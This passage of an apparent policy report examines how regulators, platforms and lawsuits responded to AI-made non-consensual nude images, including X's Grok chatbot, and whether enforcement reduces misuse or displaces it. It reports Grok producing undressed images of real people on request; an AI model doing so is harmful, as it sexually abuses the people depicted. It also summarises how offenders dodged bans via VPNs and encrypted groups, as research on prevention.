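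The objection is a good one against blocking all of X, which would silence millions of people who never used the image tool. Ofcom accepts this and says it would rarely ask for a blocking order because of the effect on free expression. A duty to have adequate systems can also push a platform to delete lawful posts, even if the regulator never identifies a specific post. But none of this is a good reason to let a chatbot make images of strangers undressed on request. X switched that function off on its platform in January, and people could still express the same political opinions there.

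### How long each actor took

The table counts days from 29 December, when use of the editing feature took off.

| Actor | First steps | Days | What prompted them | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French prosecutors | Added the images to an existing case | 4 | A report from two members of parliament | Investigating judges took over in May |
| Ofcom | Demanded an explanation; opened an investigation | 7; 14 | Public reports of abuse | No provisional decision by mid-October |
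| X | Limited the tool to paying users; blocked undressing | 10 or 11; 16 | Public condemnation and government pressure | Fewer images on X; later tests found gaps |
| European Commission | Opened a case | 28 | Signs that the risks had already caused harm | Still open |
| Oregon and Virginia | Sued SpaceX | About 330 | Alleged deception of consumers | Only just begun |

None of these authorities had reached a final decision on Grok by early December, yet X changed the product within 16 days. The threat of enforcement probably mattered more than the procedure. X introduced its first limit at about the time of Ofcom's deadline, and its second two days after Ofcom opened the investigation. But other governments, victims and newspapers were also pressing X then, so nobody can credit the changes to one regulator.

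X probably would not have acted as quickly without outside pressure. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images. A company in that position loses traffic by fixing the problem, so it has little commercial reason to do so until it expects fines, lawsuits and bans to cost more than the lost traffic.

Ofcom has defended its pace by pointing out that a rushed decision may not survive an appeal. That is a good reason to take months over a fine, but the victims needed action in the first week. Ofcom can order a company to take specific steps only after finding a breach, and the court orders available sooner affect an entire site. A power to suspend a single new feature for a few weeks, on strong preliminary evidence and with a quick right of appeal, would have suited this case much better, because everyone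 could have kept posting on X.

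## Does enforcement reduce misuse or move it elsewhere?

When X blocked Grok from undressing people in images in January 2026, some users probably gave up and others presumably switched to a different app. A block that only causes displacement, where misuse moves to a place with weaker rules, doesn't protect anyone from fake nudes. Fontana and colleagues collected their Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, weeks after the block, and found sexualised images of real people throughout. They had no comparable figures from before the block and could not see what users did after a refusal. Their study therefore shows that the abuse continued on X, but not how much of it the block had stopped or moved.

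### What a good test would need

A good test needs a count of misuse before and after the measure, a comparison group that the measure did not affect, and data on the places where users might go. Suppose a site for fake nudes that gets 500 new posts a week closes, and the fakes section of a rival forum then grows from 1,000 posts a week to 1,300. The forum's other sections grow by 10%, so the fakes section would probably have reached 1,100 anyway. Of the closed site's 500 weekly posts, about 200 seem to have moved to the rival and about 300 seem to have stopped. A researcher who looked only at the rival would conclude that the closure had increased misuse.

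Such data are rare because people mostly make these pictures in private, and the companies that could count the requests seldom publish them. Forum users are often anonymous, so nobody can follow them from one site to the next. Laws, closures and better image generators also tend to arrive within months of each other, so it is hard to tell which caused a change.

### After MrDeepFakes closed

The closest thing to a proper test concerns MrDeepFakes, a website for sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities. By November 2023, its videos depicted about 3,800 people and had more than 1.5 billion views, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The site closed on 5 May 2025 after a company withdrew a critical service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

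In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) treated the vote and the closure as one event and studied three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. For each section that hosted fakes, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the same forum's other pornographic sections. They chose the weights so that the mix closely followed the fakes section before the vote. Any gap between the two after the vote was their estimate of the event's effect.

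To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the event had affected it. The section that departed most sharply from its control ranked first.

| Section | Average gap in posts per week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
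| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. They read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on 4chan and found that 86.1% asked for a fake sexual image, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate. They left Websites A and B unnamed to avoid sending them visitors.

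The study is good evidence that posting on these forums did not collapse, but much weaker evidence that contributors moved from MrDeepFakes to other sites. MrDeepFakes had about 48,700 posts with pictures or videos over seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that. Even if every MrDeepFakes contributor had moved there, they could hardly account for the increase unless MrDeepFakes had been far busier at the end than on average.

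Much of the growth more likely happened because image generators were getting better and cheaper. The synthetic control can't remove this effect, because the ordinary sections it uses contain mostly real photographs. Website A's increase also began in March, before either event. The law could even have slowed growth on the three forums.

The study also tested the announcement of a law more than its enforcement, because platforms did not have to remove reported images until May 2026, eight months after the data end. It counted only people who post, and some of MrDeepFakes' enormous audience may not have looked for a replacement.

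### Earlier bans on online communities

In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including one that mocked fat people and one for racist abuse. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that more of these forums' users left Reddit than normally would have, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The Reddit forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. This is strong evidence that a ban can change behaviour on the site that imposes it, but the study did not follow the people who left Reddit.

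A later study, also co-written by Horta Ribeiro, did look at what happened after users left. When two Reddit communities moved to their own websites, both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but one showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

Closures of commercial sites look less successful. In 2018 two large websites for sex advertisements closed soon after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarise research which found that, within months, advertisements and visitors had increased at sites beyond the reach of US law. Arrests for prostitution and violence against women did not noticeably change. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that MrDeepFakes opened about a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers.

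### Why AI tools are harder to ban than communities

People join a hateful forum because of its other members, so a ban breaks up a community that takes years to rebuild. A nudification tool doesn't need other users. If one closes, a man who wants a fake nude of a colleague can switch in a few minutes to any of dozens of interchangeable websites, or to a model on his own computer.

This argument is right about websites that do all the work, but people who make images on their own computers often depend on others. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from a 4chan thread devoted to such images. Among users with names, 71 started to post images after first taking part in some other way, and 40 of these had earlier exchanged messages with someone who taught or shared tools. People who are keen to learn also look for teachers, so the teachers may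 not have caused the change. Still, by the researchers' automated count, only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image received one in reply, so most people who asked had to learn to make images themselves, pay a website or go without.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. The same study found that mentions of models and other tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, which Medeiros and colleagues consider possible displacement. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't show how common such mentions were before it.

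One user complained in July that since the ban people had been making new add-ons privately, and that he couldn't find ones for two celebrities he wanted. The guides users shared linked to 156 add-ons imitating 141 women. Only about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted are known to have reappeared on Hugging Face. If most of the rest stayed out of public view, the ban made it much harder to find a ready-made model of a particular woman, though anyone with the skill could still make one.

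Changing what users earn for promoting an app can also reduce how often they mention it. On Reddit, people advertised nudification apps mainly through referral links, which earned them free credits. In October 2025 the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits, and mentions of it fell sharply. Some users moved to other apps. The company seems to have acted for its own reasons, but a regulator or payment firm that cut off such rewards might get a similar result.

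### Lawsuits, traffic and national blocks

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites. The sites had received a combined 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. The first company to settle, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again, according to the city attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

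By February 2026, 11 of the sites had closed, "at least in California", Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026) in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. Someone in Nevada can still use a site closed only in California to make fake nude images of Californians. Two defendants had settled, and Chiu expected to win by default against at least three that had not answered the suit. After 18 months, his office was still trying to serve another defendant with the suit.

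Nobody seems to have measured where the visitors to those 11 sites went. Indicator followed ten of the most popular nudification sites and counted more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them, Clothoff, had nearly two million visits, over twice its earlier monthly average. Users moving to Clothoff from other sites could explain why its traffic doubled while the total hardly changed, but Clothoff may simply have advertised more.

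These traffic figures don't show whether the business shrank or grew, because they cover three different lists of sites. The 16 sites in the lawsuit had about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, Indicator's ten had 10 million in late 2025, and the ten busiest on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list had about 54 million that winter. The last list also includes face-swapping and photo-editing tools. Indicator had no earlier revenue figure to compare with its 2025 estimate, which it believed was the first for these sites. To measure a trend, the same researchers would have to repeat the same count every few months, adding new sites as they appear.

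National blocks have produced little evidence either. On 1 April 2026, 163 of the 181 sites on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list were reachable from Britain, despite the country's new laws. The other 18 may have withdrawn or been offline for unrelated reasons. Users can get round a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. The administrators of Website B promised to follow Britain's age-check rules and encouraged their users to get a VPN. There appears to be no study of whether people in the countries that banned Grok in January made fewer such images or used another tool until the bans ended.

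### What people condemn and what they do

People do most of the enforcement of social norms themselves, without a company or a court. Someone whose friend shows them a fake nude can object, refuse to pass it on or tell the woman in it. This only works if people disapprove, and they mostly do. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and others, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about such images. Respondents generally considered them harmful, even though many knew little about them. About 1.8% admitted to some form of this abuse, and 2.2% said they had been victims.

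People in countries with laws against such images also reported committing the abuse, which the researchers took as a sign that the laws may not be enough to deter it. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a law can reduce an offence without eliminating it, and a single survey can't show what the rate would have been without the laws.

A 2024 US survey, which Fontana and colleagues summarise, found strong opposition to making and sharing AI-made intimate images, especially those showing sexual acts. Opinions varied with the respondent's gender and the maker's relationship to the victim. Other research has found that some people object less to viewing such images than to making them. This weakens informal enforcement, since a boy who would never make a fake may still look at one and say nothing.

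Surveys of young people suggest that the abuse is now fairly common. Mantzarlis cites research for UNICEF which estimated that 1.2 million children had been targeted in 11 countries, including as many as one child in 25 in some of them. He also cites a figure of 6% for American teenagers. Indicator reports that one in five young people in a Save the Children survey in Spain said they had been targeted before they turned 18. The questions and the groups surveyed probably differed, so the figures don't show that Spain has several times as much abuse. The surveys also count victims, who may outnumber perpetrators because one boy can make pictures of a whole class.

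Misuse can persist despite widespread disapproval because offenders can hide what they do, or show it only to people who approve. On the 4chan thread, nearly 90% of reactions to a shared add-on file were positive. A man who posts there gets praise from the only people who know what he did, so he never encounters anyone else's disapproval. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, an interview study with makers and victims, concludes that people can make sexualized deepfakes easily and largely without facing or fearing consequences.

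Knowing the law doesn't necessarily change this. When a 4chan user asked whether the new American law had led to any arrests, another said it hadn't and that people still posted celebrity deepfakes every day. This fits the older research on deterrence, in which the chance of being caught matters most. But the law did lead some of the most experienced users to change how they shared, though they didn't stop. Several moved their more extreme pictures to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, partly because they believed the law did not cover sharing there. Another was known to distribute add-ons only through torrents, a way of sharing files without a central website, because he was American.

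### Warnings to people who are about to offend

A warning can make an offender feel observed at the moment of decision. The most relevant experiment, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, used a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The researchers randomly divided 528 men aged 18 to 32 into three groups as they tried to enter. Of those who saw no warning, 60% went ahead, compared with 43% of those who saw a text message saying that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and 38% of those who saw the message with an animation.

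A single sentence therefore deterred more than a quarter of the men who would otherwise have continued. The groups were small enough that the additional effect of the animation could easily be due to chance. The men did not know they were in an experiment, which makes the result more believable than a survey answer. But the researchers could not see whether those who turned back went to another site.

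Google has tested warnings to people who search for child sexual abuse material on a far larger scale. In February 2025 it changed the message above the search results in several countries. The old message mainly explained how to report such material, while the new one stressed the consequences for the searcher and offered confidential help. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine of these countries with about 372,000 in five countries where Google never showed a message.

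The new message reduced the share of sessions with a repeat search for such material by 3.8 percentage points from the level expected under the old one. That is about 3,800 fewer such sessions in every 100,000. The effect of having any warning at all is probably larger, because the study measured only the improvement from one message to another. But the study followed people only until the end of the session, so those who stopped may have returned the next day or used a different search engine.

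On Pornhub, a warning and a chatbot that offered help led to fewer searches for child sexual abuse material. Of the people who saw the warning, 82% did not search for such material again in that session, though some of them would have stopped without it.

Even people who have gone to some trouble to find abuse material respond to what a warning says. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) describes a 70-day experiment on Ahmia, a search engine for dark-web sites, which people normally visit using software that hides their identity. Ahmia showed different warnings on different days and, on every tenth day, chose them at random. Protect Children, a Finnish organisation, reports that the share of warnings that led to a click on a self-help programme rose from 8.73% to 15.67%, and that a message about the harm to children worked best. These clicks are encouraging, but they don't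 show that anyone stopped searching.

These results may not carry over to nudification. Almost everyone knows that child abuse material is illegal, whereas a teenager looking for an undressing app may see it as a prank. A warning could work better on him because it tells him something new, or worse because he doesn't expect to be punished. *Think Twice Before You Search* (Rao and Thakur, 2025) describes searches for non-consensual intimate images as an under-studied part of the problem. Google or Microsoft could test warnings quite easily by showing one on a random half of searches for undressing tools and comparing how many people in each half click through to a tool. Search engines send these sites so many of their visitors that even a modest effect would matter.

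### Lessons at school and online

Education is meant to change what people want to do before they look for a tool. University College Cork's *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026) describes a free ten-minute online lesson, developed by the university's researchers, that challenges common myths about deepfake pornography. In trials with thousands of adults and a large group of students, people who took the lesson believed fewer of the myths and said they were less likely to watch, share or make such images. The university had not yet tested it with secondary school pupils, the group schools worry about most.

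People's answers just after a lesson are weak evidence of what they will do months later, particularly when the lesson has just told them the right answer. *School prevention of non-consensual sexting among middle adolescents* is more informative because it had a control group and a six-month follow-up. Pupils who took the programme were less involved in sending, receiving and forwarding sexual messages and pictures without consent than pupils who did not. The programme was not about AI, but fake nudes also spread through schools by forwarding.

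### Casual users and determined ones

Some people argue that enforcement reduces misuse because most users are casual, and a little extra effort or a moment's doubt will stop many of them. Others argue that determined users will move to services with no safeguards, where nobody can watch them. Research supports both views, largely because the studies covered different groups of people.

The warning experiments mostly reached people who had typed a search or clicked on a link, many of them probably out of curiosity. The forum studies covered people who had already registered, posted or learned to use image models. About 11,000 people posted in Website A's fakes section during the study, while nudification sites have around 40 million visitors a month. The forum results may therefore be weak evidence about the typical visitor to a nudification site, who has no community to move with and may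 not bother to look for another tool.

Whether it is enough to stop casual users depends on what one counts. Suppose 900 casual users each make two pictures of one woman, and 100 determined users each make 200 pictures of five women. If enforcement stops half of the casual users and none of the determined ones, there are 45% fewer offenders and 32% fewer victims (450 women), but only 4% fewer pictures. A researcher who counts posts on a forum would therefore conclude that almost nothing had changed.

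The numbers are invented, but real activity is also concentrated among a few people. On the 4chan thread, ten people wrote roughly two thirds of the posts by named users. The police or a platform could investigate ten people individually, but not millions of casual visitors.

Displacement can also make the remaining abuse worse. Researchers, journalists and police can read public threads, and a victim may discover her picture there. When the most committed users move to encrypted groups, they take their most extreme material with them, and it becomes much harder for outsiders to read and for victims to discover. But private groups are also harder for curious newcomers to find, and fewer newcomers would mean fewer people who learn to make the pictures.
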